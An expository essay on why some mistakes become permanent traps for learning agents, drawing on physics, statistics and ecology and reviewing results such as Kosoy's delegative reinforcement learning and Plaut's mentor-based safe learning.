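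In this proof the interaction varies from case to case. *More on Intractability of Thermalization* (Matsumoto, 2025) shows that the problem remains undecidable when the interaction is fixed and only the starting state varies, so, as with Rule 110, knowing the law perfectly is not enough to solve it. A small change to the starting state of all the sites can determine whether the average site stays close to how it began or moves far from it.

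Real systems are finite, so whether they thermalize always has a computable answer, but it may be far too hard to compute. Deciding whether a quantity settles at a given value is PSPACE-complete, according to *The Complexity of Thermalization in Finite Quantum Systems* (Devulapalli, Mooney and Watson, 2025). This means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but unlimited time. Even a quantum computer probably can't solve it efficiently in general. A quantum computer can efficiently decide whether the system thermalizes within a moderate time, although an ordinary computer probably can't. This easier question is the relevant one for an agent with a limited horizon.

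These results are compatible with Pilatowsky-Cameo and Choi's theorem, which concerns typical starting states and doesn't identify the exceptions. Shiraishi and Matsumoto acknowledge that their model is highly artificial and that physicists may still prove that particular systems thermalize. So an agent can reasonably expect most ordinary disturbances to dissipate, but it can't derive this from locality and symmetry alone and has no general test for which disturbances won't.

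### Undoing effects with energy from outside

Kosoy thought that dissipation, like locality, helps make the environment effectively reversible for humanity, as long as nobody applies too much "optimization power". She suggested measuring this power by how far an agent departs from a baseline policy (a familiar way of acting), and perhaps also by how much computation it uses to choose its actions.

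Even in a world where most disturbances fade, a deliberate plan can do permanent harm. Random disturbances may almost never hit upon the rare action whose effects last, but an agent that searches for powerful effects may find it quickly. Similarly, if only one combination in a million opens a lock, someone who turns the dials at random will almost certainly fail for a long time, while a skilled safecracker who listens to the clicks may need only minutes.

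Effective reversibility also needs energy, because under the second law of thermodynamics every repair uses up some usable energy. Reheating the cold cup of coffee by 60 degrees takes about 63,000 joules, which full sunlight delivers to a square metre in about a minute. The person who wanted hot coffee then has it again, even though the molecules haven't returned to their earlier positions.

With only a million-joule battery, we could reheat the cup 15 times, and after that a cold cup would stay cold. Each mistake would do a little permanent harm by draining the battery. This is why Kosoy asked for a reliable long-term source of negentropy, a measure of how far something is from maximum disorder, and named the sun as an example. Earth sends about as much energy back into space as it receives from the sun, but each outgoing joule carries roughly 20 times as much entropy. Life and human repairs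 can therefore create order on Earth without breaking the second law.

It also matters that nothing people did yesterday affects how much sunlight arrives today. A forager who burns the winter's firewood in October, by contrast, can't get it back by being careful in November. The sun will keep shining for billions of years, which is long enough for an agent planning centuries ahead. But to make repairs, the agent also needs working equipment, such as crops or solar panels, and it can destroy those.

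Kosoy suggested relaxing the condition to allow irreversible changes if they stay localized and there is enough space. Suppose 1,000 two-button panels have the same wiring, and each controls one thousandth of the total reward. The learner presses button A on one panel. If this leads to hell, that panel gives its share of −1 forever, but the learner can press B on all the others. It then receives 0.998 per step instead of 1. This permanent loss is too small to count as a trap in the fixed-discount sense.

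This works only because the wiring is the same everywhere, the damage stays with one panel, and the learner can still reach the others. The number of experiments also has to be small compared with the number of panels. If answering each of 1,000 independent questions used up a panel, a learner with 1,000 panels would have none left on which to use the answers.

### What dissipation destroys

The process that cools coffee also turns a burning manuscript into ash, smoke and heat. Under reversible laws, the exact state of the smoke and the escaping light still determines every word of the text, but no agent can collect that information, so the text is lost to any reader. After an animal dies, the same process gradually breaks up the arrangement of molecules that kept it alive.

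To restore something, an agent needs a description of it as well as energy, and sunlight supplies only the energy. Reheating coffee requires almost no description, but restoring a burnt book requires every word, and by the data-processing inequality nobody can extract more information about the text from the remains than the remains still contain. If a copy survives in another city, a printer can easily replace the burnt one. If five copies each have a 20% chance of burning within a century, and the fires are independent, the chance of losing all five is about 0.03%. Copies in the same building would probably burn together, so locality protects the text only if someone spreads the copies out.

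We should therefore distinguish the fading of disturbances from the loss of structures. Dissipation undoes damage when an agent values a state that its surroundings return to by themselves, such as clean air after a small fire, but causes damage when the agent values something far from equilibrium, such as a living body or a library. Mixing can erase both disturbances and structures. All starting points in a mixing world lead to the same long-run conditions, which may be terrible. In that case there are no traps only because nobody could have avoided the outcome, as with the heat death of the universe.

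Learners depend on structures that last. If a learner's memory faded as fast as the message in the example, the learner would remember almost nothing of a lesson after 50 steps. A world where everything fades quickly would therefore be useless for learning, even though no mistake in it would have lasting consequences. A learner needs a world where disturbances in air and water fade quickly but brains, tools and books last much longer.

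Friction can also make a mistake permanent. A marble sits at the bottom of a valley, with another valley beyond a ridge. After a small push, friction brings the marble back to rest where it started. But if a push carries it over the ridge, friction brings it to rest in the other valley, where it stays. Without friction, it would keep rolling back and forth between the two.

Heat gives very small objects random kicks, which occasionally carry them over such a ridge. The average wait for this is roughly

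$$\tau=\tau_0\,e^{E/kT}$$

where $E$ is the energy needed to cross the ridge, $kT$ is the typical energy of a kick at temperature $T$, and $\tau_0$ is the time between attempts. For molecules, $\tau_0$ may be around $10^{-13}$ seconds. The wait is then about six and a half hours if the ridge is 40 times as high as a typical kick, and about 360,000 years if it is 60 times as high. This explains how some things can last for ages in a world where others fade within hours. It applies equally to a structure we want to keep and to a harmful one we would like to be rid of.

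### Effects that grow or build up

In a chain reaction, each event triggers others. If each burning tree sets fire to an average of 0.9 others, a fire that starts with one tree burns about ten trees and goes out. If the average is 1.1, and there is plenty of forest, about 117 trees catch fire in the fiftieth round alone. A slightly drier summer could raise the average from 0.9 to 1.1. Someone who has seen many small fires go out in wet years may wrongly expect a fire in a dry year to fade as quickly. That fire stops when it runs out of fuel, and its heat escapes into space, but only after it has destroyed the forest.

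Living things can make their effects last by reproducing. A bacterium that divides every 20 minutes has about a billion descendants after ten hours if food and space allow. Each new cell contains a copy of the instructions for making more, so the information doesn't fade as it does when a message passes along a line of people who mishear it. Reproduction needs usable energy, which for most life on Earth comes from the sun. Sunlight, which makes repairs possible, therefore also powers some of the effects that people find hardest to undo.

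Harm can also build up without anything growing by itself. Suppose that every year a factory releases one tonne of a substance into a lake and natural processes remove a fraction $r$ of the amount present. The amount in the lake levels off at about $1/r$ tonnes. With $r=0.1$ this is ten tonnes, and most of it disappears within a couple of decades after the factory closes. With $r=0.001$ the lake contains about 95 tonnes after a century, still far below its limit of 1,000. If the fish die at 90 tonnes, the releases will seem harmless to the factory's owners for the first 90 years.

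Spreading out makes such a substance harder to remove, since picking up a sealed barrel is easier than filtering a lake. Dilution solves the problem only if the harm comes from a high concentration in one place rather than from the total amount. Some animals also concentrate a diluted poison again by eating contaminated food for years. The effect then returns after seeming to have dissipated, and the affected animal may live far from where someone released the poison.

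## Averages, scales and small models of large things

An earthquake has many immediate effects, from broken shelves to blocked roads. According to the fifth item on the 2018 list, its long-run importance depends on how much it disrupted production and harmed people's health. So residents who want to know whether their town could recover need to predict only a few totals, which are often much easier to predict than the events behind them.

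Suppose an earthquake destroys each of 10,000 houses with probability one half, independently of the others. Nobody can tell beforehand which houses will fall, but the number will be about 5,000, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the mean) of 50, or 1%. In general, if each of $n$ independent parts contributes $\mu$ on average with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the total has a mean of $n\mu$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt n$. Its relative fluctuation is therefore

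$$\frac{\sigma\sqrt n}{n\mu}=\frac{\sigma}{\mu}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt n}$$

For the houses $\sigma=\mu$, so the fluctuation is 1% for $10^4$ houses and would be 0.01% for $10^8$. The law of large numbers is the theorem that the average of such parts approaches its expected value as their number grows.

*Prediction* (2010) puts the number of molecules in an office room at about $10^{25}$. Each molecule's path is chaotic and becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. But the number in the left half of the room typically differs from its mean by only about three parts in ten trillion, so nobody has to worry that the air will gather at one end and leave people at the other to suffocate.

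The calculation for the houses depends on their independence, which a real earthquake violates because the same shaking hits all of them.

### When a summary can predict itself

An agent that describes its situation only as "healthy" or "ill" can use the regret guarantees for MDPs if this description is enough to predict whether it will be healthy or ill next. The mathematicians John Kemeny and J. Laurie Snell called this property lumpability. A process is lumpable if, for any two groups of states $A$ and $B$, and any two states $x$ and $x'$ in $A$,

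$$\sum_{y\in B}P(x,y)=\sum_{y\in B}P(x',y)$$

where $P(x,y)$ is the probability of moving from $x$ to $y$ in one step. Wherever the process is within $A$, it must have the same chance of moving into $B$.

Take a forager who is healthy on the north shore of a lake, healthy on the south shore, or ill. In that order, let the daily probabilities be

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.3&0.1\\0.5&0.4&0.1\\0.2&0.3&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

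On either shore, a healthy forager falls ill with probability 0.1 each day, and an ill one recovers with probability 0.5. We can therefore merge the two shores in our model and calculate that the forager is healthy five days out of six in the long run. If the risk of falling ill on the south shore were 0.3 instead, we would also need to know which shore a healthy forager is on to calculate tomorrow's risk.

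Such details matter most when they hide a trap. Suppose that on one healthy day in 1,000 the forager is at the edge of a cliff, where walking on is fatal with probability one half. The coarse description gives walking a 0.05% risk of death on every healthy day, which is correct on average but doesn't help the forager decide when to stop. For an agent that chooses its actions, the condition must hold separately for each action, and the merged states must also give the same reward.

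### What survives over long distances

A message loses information as it passes along a line of people who sometimes mishear it. John Wentworth's telephone theorem, which *Uncharitable Summary* presents with readers' objections, describes what can survive. Let $M_0$ be the original message and $M_1, M_2,\dots$ the later versions, each of which depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. By the data-processing inequality, information about $M_0$ can't increase along the line. It also can't fall below zero, so the losses must eventually become negligible.

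*Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise*, by Leon Lang, states and proves the result for variables with finitely many values. Version $n+1$ carries exactly as much information about $M_0$ as version $n$ if and only if there are functions $f_n$ and $f_{n+1}$ with

$$f_n(M_n)=f_{n+1}(M_{n+1})\quad\text{with probability 1}$$

and each function's value contains everything that its version reveals about $M_0$. To find these functions, let $f_n$ be the probabilities that someone who hears version $n$ would assign to the possible original messages. If the next step loses nothing, someone who hears the next version must assign the same probabilities, so these are the quantity that stays constant. For example, if everyone garbles the words but keeps the length of the message, only the length survives.

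Wentworth applies this to a closed box of gas, where the versions are the states of all the molecules at successive times. Chaos scrambles the details, so only conserved quantities such as the energy, the number of molecules and the volume help with long-term predictions.

Information can also survive through averages. Suppose someone cuts two pieces of string to match an original, throws the original away, and repeats this with every new piece. After 20 rounds there are about a million pieces. If each cut has an independent error of about 1 mm, the pieces typically differ from the original by 4.5 mm, but their average is off by only about 1 mm, and further rounds hardly change it. Wentworth suspects that such an average is always involved when information survives without being exactly conserved at any step, but he offers no proof, and Lang's version covers only exact conservation.

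One reader called the mathematics "pretty tautological" because it is close to the statement that whatever isn't lost is kept. Another objected that people can regain lost information, for example by asking the speaker again or looking in a book. The theorem still applies if each version includes the speaker's memory and the book, but it is then less useful for working out where to look for the surviving information.

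The theorem can help an agent foresee traps, because permanent harm is a lasting trace of an action. On the two-button panel, for example, the learner's destination never changes after it presses a button. The agent can therefore concentrate on things that persist, such as the number of living members of a species or the amount of a poison that doesn't decay. The theorem doesn't imply that these things are few or easy to recognise. The text of the burnt manuscript persists too, but in smoke that nobody can read. Only a few quantities survive for practical purposes, and this is due to chaotic dynamics and observers' limited senses rather than the theorem.

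Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when different agents must arrive at the same summary. They consider two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and call a summary $\Lambda$ a natural latent if it meets two conditions. Mediation means that the parts are independent once we know $\Lambda$, and redundancy means that either part alone is enough to determine $\Lambda$. The temperature of a gas approximately meets both conditions for two separate regions. Measuring either region gives almost the same temperature, and once we know the temperature, we can learn almost nothing more about the molecules in one region from those in the other.

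They proved that any variable that mediates between the two parts determines every summary that is redundant across them. The variable that explains the parts' connection must contain any information that both parts reveal. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$, and each explains the connection through some mediating variable. Alice can be sure that Bob's variable determines hers, whichever one he chose, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

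The result also holds approximately. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and records whether heads or tails is in the majority in each batch. Given one batch, the remaining uncertainty about the other batch's majority is 0.058 bits on average. The theorem then implies that the bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

Redundancy can help a learner avoid traps, because a small, safe sample may reveal the state of the whole. A cook can tell from one spoonful whether a well-stirred pot of soup is too salty. Natural latents may also make warnings easier to pass on, since the listener already has the information needed to form the speaker's concept.

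But many things have no natural latent. In the line of people who mishear a yes-or-no message 5% of the time, two neighbours' versions are related, but neither determines anything about the other with certainty. An exact natural latent exists only if the two parts are independent given some quantity on which they always agree.

### Details that stop mattering

A learner must also learn the laws of its world, and many details of those laws may have no visible effect. *Invariance before structure* (2026) distinguishes state-space compression from parameter-space compression. In the first, a coarse description of a system's state predicts its future. In the second, the system's behaviour depends on only a few combinations of its parameters.

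In *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (2013), Machta, Chachra and colleagues studied the second effect in a model of particles that hop along a line. Seven parameters give the probabilities that a particle stays where it is or moves to one of the six nearest sites. All the particles start at the same site, and an observer later counts the particles at each site. Machta and colleagues calculated how easily these counts distinguish slightly different parameter values.

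After one step, the observer can measure all seven parameters equally well. After several steps, two combinations of them become easier to measure: the rate at which particles appear or disappear, and their drift in one direction. The rate at which the particles spread becomes harder to measure, and finer features of the hopping become harder still. This is why we can predict how ink spreads in a glass without knowing the shape of a water molecule, but can't infer that shape from the spreading.

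This result has a weakness for a learner worried about traps: it describes what an observer sees of the particles as a whole, while rare events can depend on details that hardly affect the average. Suppose that in one world particles hop one site left or right with equal probability, and in another they hop three sites left or right with probability 1/18 each and otherwise stay put. Both worlds have zero drift and the same average spread. But if it is fatal for even one particle to reach site 11 or beyond, an agent in the first world is safe for ten steps, while an agent in the second faces a risk of about one in 1,000 from each particle in that time.

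Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, looked for coarse descriptions of cellular automata whose exact future nobody can calculate faster than by running them. They divided the row into blocks of $N$ cells and gave each block a single new value. They then imposed a deterministic version of lumpability, requiring that running the automaton for $N$ steps and summarising the result give the same answer as summarising first and running a simpler automaton for one step.

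They tried this on the 256 simplest automata, in which each cell is 0 or 1 and its next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. They found coarse descriptions for 240 and could not tell whether they failed with the other 16 for a deep reason or for lack of computing power. Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random, but if a block of three cells counts as 1 only when all three cells are 1, the blocks follow Rule 128, in which every stretch of 1s shrinks steadily from both ends. Changing one cell may alter the detailed pattern arbitrarily far away and arbitrarily far into the future, yet leave the coarse pattern unchanged.

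Israeli and Goldenfeld's result for Rule 110, which can run any program, is much weaker. The sequence 01010 can occur in the starting pattern but never afterwards, so a description that records only whether a block contains this sequence is perfectly predictable but carries almost no information. They acknowledge that this is trivial, whereas *Prediction* credits them with finding that Rule 110 becomes relatively simple and predictable. Such a description doesn't help a learner facing a two-button panel built from Rule 110, because it doesn't show which button leads to hell.

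Israeli and Goldenfeld's longer study, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, gives a somewhat better example in another automaton that can run any program. By choosing suitable values for the unspecified parts of its rule, they could describe it using four kinds of blocks that never change. This description captures the lasting structures but not the more complicated patterns around them. They conjecture that almost all automata have a coarse description at a large enough scale, and support this with numerical experiments but no proof. Even if they are right, an agent still needs a coarse description that includes what it cares about.

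### Kosoy's three hierarchies

In her 2018 agenda, Kosoy proposed building such separations of scale into learning theory. She argued that people would probably never have understood physics as well as they do if studying larger things had first required a theory of the smallest particles. She distinguished three hierarchies.

In a temporal hierarchy, some processes are much slower than others. One could model it as an MDP whose higher levels change so slowly that, on their timescale, the lower levels are always in equilibrium. For example, a farmer who studies soil erosion over decades can treat the weather as a fixed distribution of wet and dry days. In a related example from Wentworth and Lorell, a process has one part that almost certainly stays the same for $T$ steps and another that mixes within that time. The lasting part is then approximately a natural latent between the beginning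 and the end.

A spatial hierarchy separates processes of different sizes. Kosoy suggested studying it through a "cellular decision process", an MDP with the structure of a cellular automaton. She hoped to connect this with the renormalization group, a method physicists use to work out how a system's laws change as they describe it in less and less detail.

An informational hierarchy is a hierarchy of hypotheses. The agent first learns which broad class its environment belongs to, then which narrower class, and so on. A forager might learn that related plants usually contain similar poisons, and would then need to know about only one plant in each family. Kosoy compared this to learning how to learn.

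Kosoy expected these hierarchies to lead to new kinds of regret bounds. Most known bounds require the learner to observe its world for many times as long as the world takes to restart or forget its past. She found this unsatisfactory because a learner with a model of the world should be able to extrapolate without waiting for the environment's full response cycle. For example, if a field has 10 cm of soil and loses 2 mm a year, a farmer who measures both can predict that the soil will be gone in 50 years. Learning this by trial and error would require losing the soil and waiting centuries for it to form again before each new trial.

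This was a hope rather than a theorem, but it is what a learner facing traps needs, because a trap has no full cycle to observe. The extrapolation holds only if the slow process continues in the same way. For example, if the farmer's soil erodes faster as it gets thinner, the farmer has less than 50 years.

### When a city can stand in for a nation

The eighth item on the 2018 list is that some phenomena have a "fractal" nature, so small things can serve as models of big ones. Rule 128 has this property exactly. If we merge its cells in pairs and count a pair as 1 only when both cells are 1, the pairs also follow Rule 128. Someone who has seen a stretch of ten 1s disappear in five steps can infer that a stretch of 1,000 will take 500.

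A city can serve as a small model of a nation when the same mechanism operates in both and the relevant quantities keep their proportions. If a road toll persuades one driver in ten to take the bus in one city, it will probably have a similar effect in other cities with similar buses and incomes. The nation can then learn from a mistake made in one city, which does much less damage than the same mistake made nationwide.

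The comparison fails when the city depends on its surroundings. A city that closes all its farms can buy food from the countryside, and a city that goes bankrupt may get help from the national government. The nation as a whole may have no such outside help. This is a problem for an agent that wants to study traps safely, because the help that protects the city during an experiment also makes the result a misleading guide to what would happen to the nation.

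Size alone can change the outcome. Damp hay produces heat throughout its volume but loses it only through its surface. A stack five times as long, wide and high produces 125 times as much heat but has only 25 times as much surface. If heat loss is proportional to the surface and to the temperature difference, and the small stack is 10 degrees warmer than the air, the large one should be 50 degrees warmer. It gets even hotter than that because warm hay produces heat faster, and it may catch fire, which would not happen in any number of experiments with small stacks.

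An experimenter who knows how the quantities scale can often correct for such differences. In the nineteenth century, the engineer William Froude used small models to test ships. A model 1/25 as long as the ship has to travel at 1/5 of the ship's speed to make the same pattern of waves, because the speed that produces a given pattern grows with the square root of the length. Friction with the water scales differently, so he calculated it separately. Small models are therefore most useful to someone who already partly understands the large system.

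### Correlations, heavy tails and tipping points

A slight dependence between the parts is enough to spoil the law of large numbers. If every pair of parts has correlation $\rho$, the relative fluctuation of the total is

$$\frac{\sigma}{\mu}\sqrt{\frac1n+\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)\rho}$$

With $\sigma=\mu$ and $\rho=0.01$, this is about 10% for 10,000 houses instead of 1%. For 100 million houses it is still 10%, because the part that comes from the correlation doesn't shrink.

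Strong correlation can turn a manageable loss into a trap. Suppose a town of 10,000 houses loses 100 a year on average. If the houses collapse independently, the town usually loses between 80 and 120 a year, and a fund that can replace 150 a year is almost always enough. If instead one earthquake per century destroys every house, the average loss is the same, but the fund is far too small.

Independence doesn't help much if single losses can be enormous. Suppose a loss is greater than $x$ with probability $x^{-1.1}$, for any $x$ of at least 1. The mean loss is 11, but more than half of this comes from losses above 534, which occur only about once in 1,000 cases. A record of 1,000 losses has a 37% chance of containing none of them, and its average will then be about 5. A record of a million losses still has a 37% chance of containing none above about 285,000, and its average will then be about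 8. If the exponent were 1 or less, the mean would be infinite, and the average would not settle at any value.

Distributions like this, in which very large values are rare but not rare enough to ignore, have heavy tails. Earthquakes one unit higher in magnitude, for example, are about ten times rarer but release about 32 times as much energy. Each step up in magnitude therefore contributes about three times as much total energy as the one below, up to the largest earthquakes possible. A town that has recorded only small earthquakes will greatly underestimate the long-run average energy release, and it may not recover from its first large one.

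Averages can also fail near a tipping point, where a small change in conditions leads to a very different outcome. In the forest where each burning tree sets fire to 0.9 others on average, the average fire burns ten trees. If a drier summer raises the 0.9 to 0.99, the average fire burns 100. But a typical fire hardly changes. If the number of trees that each one sets alight follows a Poisson distribution, the share of fires that burn at most two trees falls only from 56% to 51%. The extra damage comes from a few huge fires, so someone who watches only ordinary fires would have little reason to suspect how close the forest is to the tipping point at 1.

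The fluctuations do give a warning, because the standard deviation of the number of burnt trees rises from about 30 to about 1,000, though measuring this takes many fires. Machta and colleagues studied this kind of tipping point in the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down and influence their neighbours. At a critical temperature the magnets form patches of every size, so the fluctuations are large at all scales. The model had 13 parameters, and as Machta and colleagues observed fewer and fewer magnets, most combinations of the parameters lost their importance, but the distance from the critical temperature and the strength of the outside magnetic field still mattered. So even where averages fail, a learner may need to watch only a few quantities. In the forest, the most important one is how many other trees each burning tree sets alight.

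## Regularities that come from other agents

Someone in the dry forest could foresee a disastrous fire if they knew which quantity to watch. They might discover that quantity by studying fires, but asking a forester would be quicker and safer. Four items on the 2018 list concern other agents: those who built the learner's surroundings, those who made the learner, copies of the learner, and neighbours who want to help it.

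### Devices that somebody understands

Changing one character in a computer program can change everything the machine does, and the effect is the same every time. According to the fourth item on the list, such a machine often has a maker, and at least some agents can understand how it works.

Precise arrangements are unlikely to arise by chance, and they tend to decay unless somebody repairs them. An engineer who builds a control panel must be able to predict roughly what its buttons do. Someone who finds the panel can look for the engineer, a manual or an experienced user, whereas a person lost near a cliff in fog has no such source of help.

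Kosoy thought that this item might take a theory beyond effective reversibility, because a learner could cope with permanent effects if it understood them beforehand. She suggested formalizing it by assuming that the agent can work out the whole environment from studying its starting region, within which it can always find its way back. A trainee pilot, for example, can read manuals and crash a simulator many times before touching a real aircraft. But Kosoy wasn't sure the assumption was justified, and she noted that it fits a very broad class of priors without giving a criterion for choosing among them.

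There are exceptions, such as a natural slope where a single skier can set off an avalanche. Other agents can add traps to the world as well as explain them, and a builder may want to keep others ignorant. In a hunter's snare, a slight movement of the foot has a large, predictable and permanent effect, and the hunter hides the snare because he understands this.

### What an agent's origin reveals

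An agent can also learn from how it came to exist. Suppose every animal of some species meets a two-button panel in its youth, and the panel has always been wired as in world X, where A leads to heaven. In the first generation, half the animals are born with an urge to press A and half with an urge to press B. Those that press B leave no offspring. The next generation inherits the urge to press A, so its members choose correctly without having seen a panel before. An animal that could reason about its origin would treat its urge as evidence that A is safe.

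The population gained this knowledge through the deaths of half its first generation, and the share that dies rises with the number of fatal options. If the panel had 1,000 buttons and only one were safe, a population of 1,000 animals with random urges would have a 37% chance of dying out in the first generation. A population of 10,000 would have about ten survivors on average.

Selection also works poorly on rare dangers. If something kills one animal in a million per generation, an inborn fear of it gives an advantage of about one in a million. In a population of a few thousand, chance differences in who has offspring will outweigh such a small advantage. Selection doesn't prepare anyone for a danger their ancestors didn't face, either. For example, nobody can smell the carbon monoxide from a faulty boiler, though many people find the smell of rotten meat disgusting.

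The same item on the list covers the engineers who write an AI system's prior. Unlike evolution, engineers can warn a system about a danger that has not yet destroyed any of its predecessors, but only if they know about the danger and can express it in a form the system can use.

### A thousand copies

Suppose 1,000 foragers live on an island and each gathers one unit of food a day. One tries an unknown berry and dies, and the others see this and avoid the berry. The population loses 0.1% of its future food, whereas a forager living alone would have lost everything. But if the berry carries a disease that kills everyone on the island, a population of any size would also lose everything.

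Timing also matters. If all 1,000 foragers taste the berry at the same feast, they all die, even though the poison harms only those who eat it. If the poison takes 30 days to kill and ten more foragers try the berry each day, about 300 will have eaten it before anyone dies. So Kosoy's remark that large numbers of people rarely try the same unusual thing at once is an important part of the explanation.

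The commenter added that successful copies can take over the resources of those that fail. If the dead foragers' land stays fertile and the survivors can double in number each generation, a population that loses 90% of its members recovers within four generations. It can keep making fatal experiments as long as births keep up with deaths. The 1,000 panels that shared the total reward could not recover this way, because each failed experiment permanently used up a panel.

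More copies also mean more chances to set off a trap that affects everyone. Suppose each forager tries one new thing a year, and each trial has a one in a million chance of killing the whole population. A single forager who lived for 1,000 years would have about a 0.1% chance of killing everyone, compared with about 63% for 1,000 foragers over the same period.

Copying others reduces the number of dangerous experiments. *Why Copy Others?* describes a computer tournament whose entrants submitted strategies for combining trial and error with social learning (learning from other individuals). Strategies that relied heavily on social learning did remarkably well, even when trial and error took no more effort than copying, because individuals often performed the most rewarding behaviour they knew and so gave copiers good behaviours to choose from.

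The selection is even stricter for deadly actions, because an agent killed by an action can't demonstrate it again. If one kind of berry in ten is quickly fatal, a forager who picks a kind at random has a 10% chance of dying from the first taste, while one who eats what a healthy old neighbour eats every day has almost no chance. Copying the neighbour doesn't protect against a poison that takes decades to act.

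But Science News noted that the winning program worked only when there were other agents to copy. The biologist Kevin Laland called social learners "information scroungers". If everybody waits for somebody else to taste the berry, nobody learns whether it is safe. Foragers who want to stay alive have a reason to let others go first, whereas copies that care only about the population can draw lots to decide who tastes it, because it makes no difference to them which one dies.

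### An advisor who knows the traps

Nearby agents who share a learner's interests will mostly try to help it. For example, parents can remove a trap by covering a garden well, or make it predictable by warning the child about wells. The cover lets the child play freely, but a child who has only known covered wells may fall into an open one elsewhere.

*Parenting* (2019) describes a method for training artificial agents with human help, loosely inspired by how people raise children. The method solves several safety problems in simple simulated worlds and is meant for environments whose dangers humans already understand.

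Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much an advisor with such knowledge can help. The learner faces one of $N$ possible MDPs, each with finitely many states, and there are no restarts. At each step it either acts itself or delegates, in which case the advisor chooses an action and the learner observes both the action and the result. The advisor must meet two conditions in every state:

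- It never takes an action that destroys long-run value.
- It takes an action that is optimal in the long run with probability greater than some $\epsilon>0$.

An advisor who knows which mushrooms are deadly, but picks at random among the edible kinds, can meet both conditions. A learner who always delegated to this advisor would be safe, but would never eat better than the advisor.

Each of the learner's $N$ hypotheses describes how the world works and what the advisor would do in it. The learner draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy under that hypothesis for a number of steps, then draws again. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis it still considers possible. If so, the action is safe and the learner takes it. Otherwise, it delegates to the advisor. It updates its beliefs after every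 step and discards hypotheses that have become too improbable.

On the two-button panel, the learner might draw world X and want to press A. But in world Y the advisor would never press A, so the learner delegates. The advisor presses the button that leads to heaven, and the learner now knows which world it is in. If it later finds another panel that it knows is wired the same way, it can press the right button itself.

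For a sufficiently patient learner, the average regret in each of the $N$ worlds is less than

$$C\left(N^6\,\ln N\,\Big(\frac1\epsilon+|\mathcal A|\Big)(\bar{\mathfrak t}+1)\right)^{1/4}(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$$

where $C$ is a constant, $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions, and $\bar{\mathfrak t}$ measures how much a mistake that isn't fatal can cost. If the horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ becomes 10,000 times as long, the bound falls to a tenth of its value. The number of delegations grows only about tenfold, so the learner depends on its advisor for a smaller and smaller share of its actions. The bound rises quickly with the number of hypotheses. Twice as many hypotheses require a horizon at least 64 times as long for the same bound.

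Dissipation affects the bound through $\bar{\mathfrak t}$, which Kosoy relates to how fast the world mixes under the best policy. In the simplest case, the bound is about three times as large when differences between starting states shrink by 0.1% per step as when they shrink by 10%. The advisor helps the learner avoid fatal mistakes, and mixing limits the harm from the other mistakes it still makes while learning by trial and error.

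The requirement that the advisor never enter a trap is very strict. The learner treats anything the advisor might do as safe, so even a tiny chance that the advisor would eat a deadly mushroom could lead the learner to eat it deliberately.

In the 2018 exchange, the commenter questioned whether a human advisor would stay reliable once the AI system had changed the situation. For example, if the system is halfway through building a nuclear reactor, an advisor who doesn't understand reactors may not know which next step is safe. Kosoy agreed that this was a real problem and proposed that the advisor explain their reasoning in a diary, which the system would then continue. If the advisor wouldn't build a reactor without explaining it, the system should follow that example. She presented this as an idea that still needed formal analysis.

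### A mentor for unfamiliar situations

Plaut and colleagues sort the assumptions that make guarantees possible despite the two-button problem into three groups. In the most common group, the agent can recover from every error, because the world restarts or the agent can always get back. This group also includes theories that evaluate the agent only from its current position, as strong asymptotic optimality does. In a second, smaller group, the agent has prior knowledge, such as a list of the actions that cause catastrophe, or one safe policy combined with regular restarts. In the third group, the agent gets outside help.

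A learner that tests a toy panel before pressing the real buttons doesn't fit neatly into these groups. It can't recover from a wrong press, nobody helps it, and it doesn't know beforehand which button is deadly. It knows beforehand only that the two panels are alike. Uniform laws would supply this weaker kind of prior knowledge.

Plaut and colleagues' agent relies on a mentor and on local generalization. It follows an ordinary learning method in familiar situations and asks the mentor for help in unfamiliar ones. It begins with no knowledge of the environment and never restarts. The researchers compare its total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting state.

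The proof starts from a standard learning problem in which catastrophe is impossible. It first adapts methods for this problem to an agent that gets feedback only when it asks. It then has the agent ask for help in unfamiliar situations, which makes the agent avoid catastrophe. Finally, it shows that any method guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in general also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. Roughly speaking, if any departure from the mentor's behaviour might be fatal, a method that is safe in all cases has to stay close to that behaviour.

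Ignoring constants, Plaut and colleagues' bound on average regret after a million steps is about 3% if states differ in one dimension and about 53% if they differ in ten. Kosoy's learner can also outperform its advisor, whereas Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that their agent will do about as well as its mentor. Because they measure regret against the mentor, an agent that follows its mentor into a trap has no regret. However, their agent doesn't need a finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth.

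Both results leave open whether a real agent can recognise when it needs help. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes experiments with CoinRun, a video game where the agent has to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to collect it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand wall.

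The agent could then hand over control to a mentor for the rest of the level. Several sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar situations did no better than asking for help at random at the start of a level. One of the two best methods was to ask with a fixed probability at each step, so that an agent that had been playing for a long time without success would probably get help. As Plaut acknowledges, this worked only because running to the wall does no harm in the game. An agent heading into a trap needs help before it notices that things are going badly.

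### Where the knowledge first came from

The advisor and the mentor start with the knowledge that the learner lacks, and neither theorem explains how they got it. Kosoy noticed that her own approach leads to the same regress, because every teacher needs an earlier one and humanity as a whole never had a teacher.

People can discover that a berry is poisonous without a teacher who already knows. Somebody may have seen a person or an animal die after eating it, eaten a little and recovered from the resulting illness, or recognised the plant as a relative of a known poison. People may also have an inborn dislike of its bitter taste because others who lacked that dislike ate bitter plants and died.

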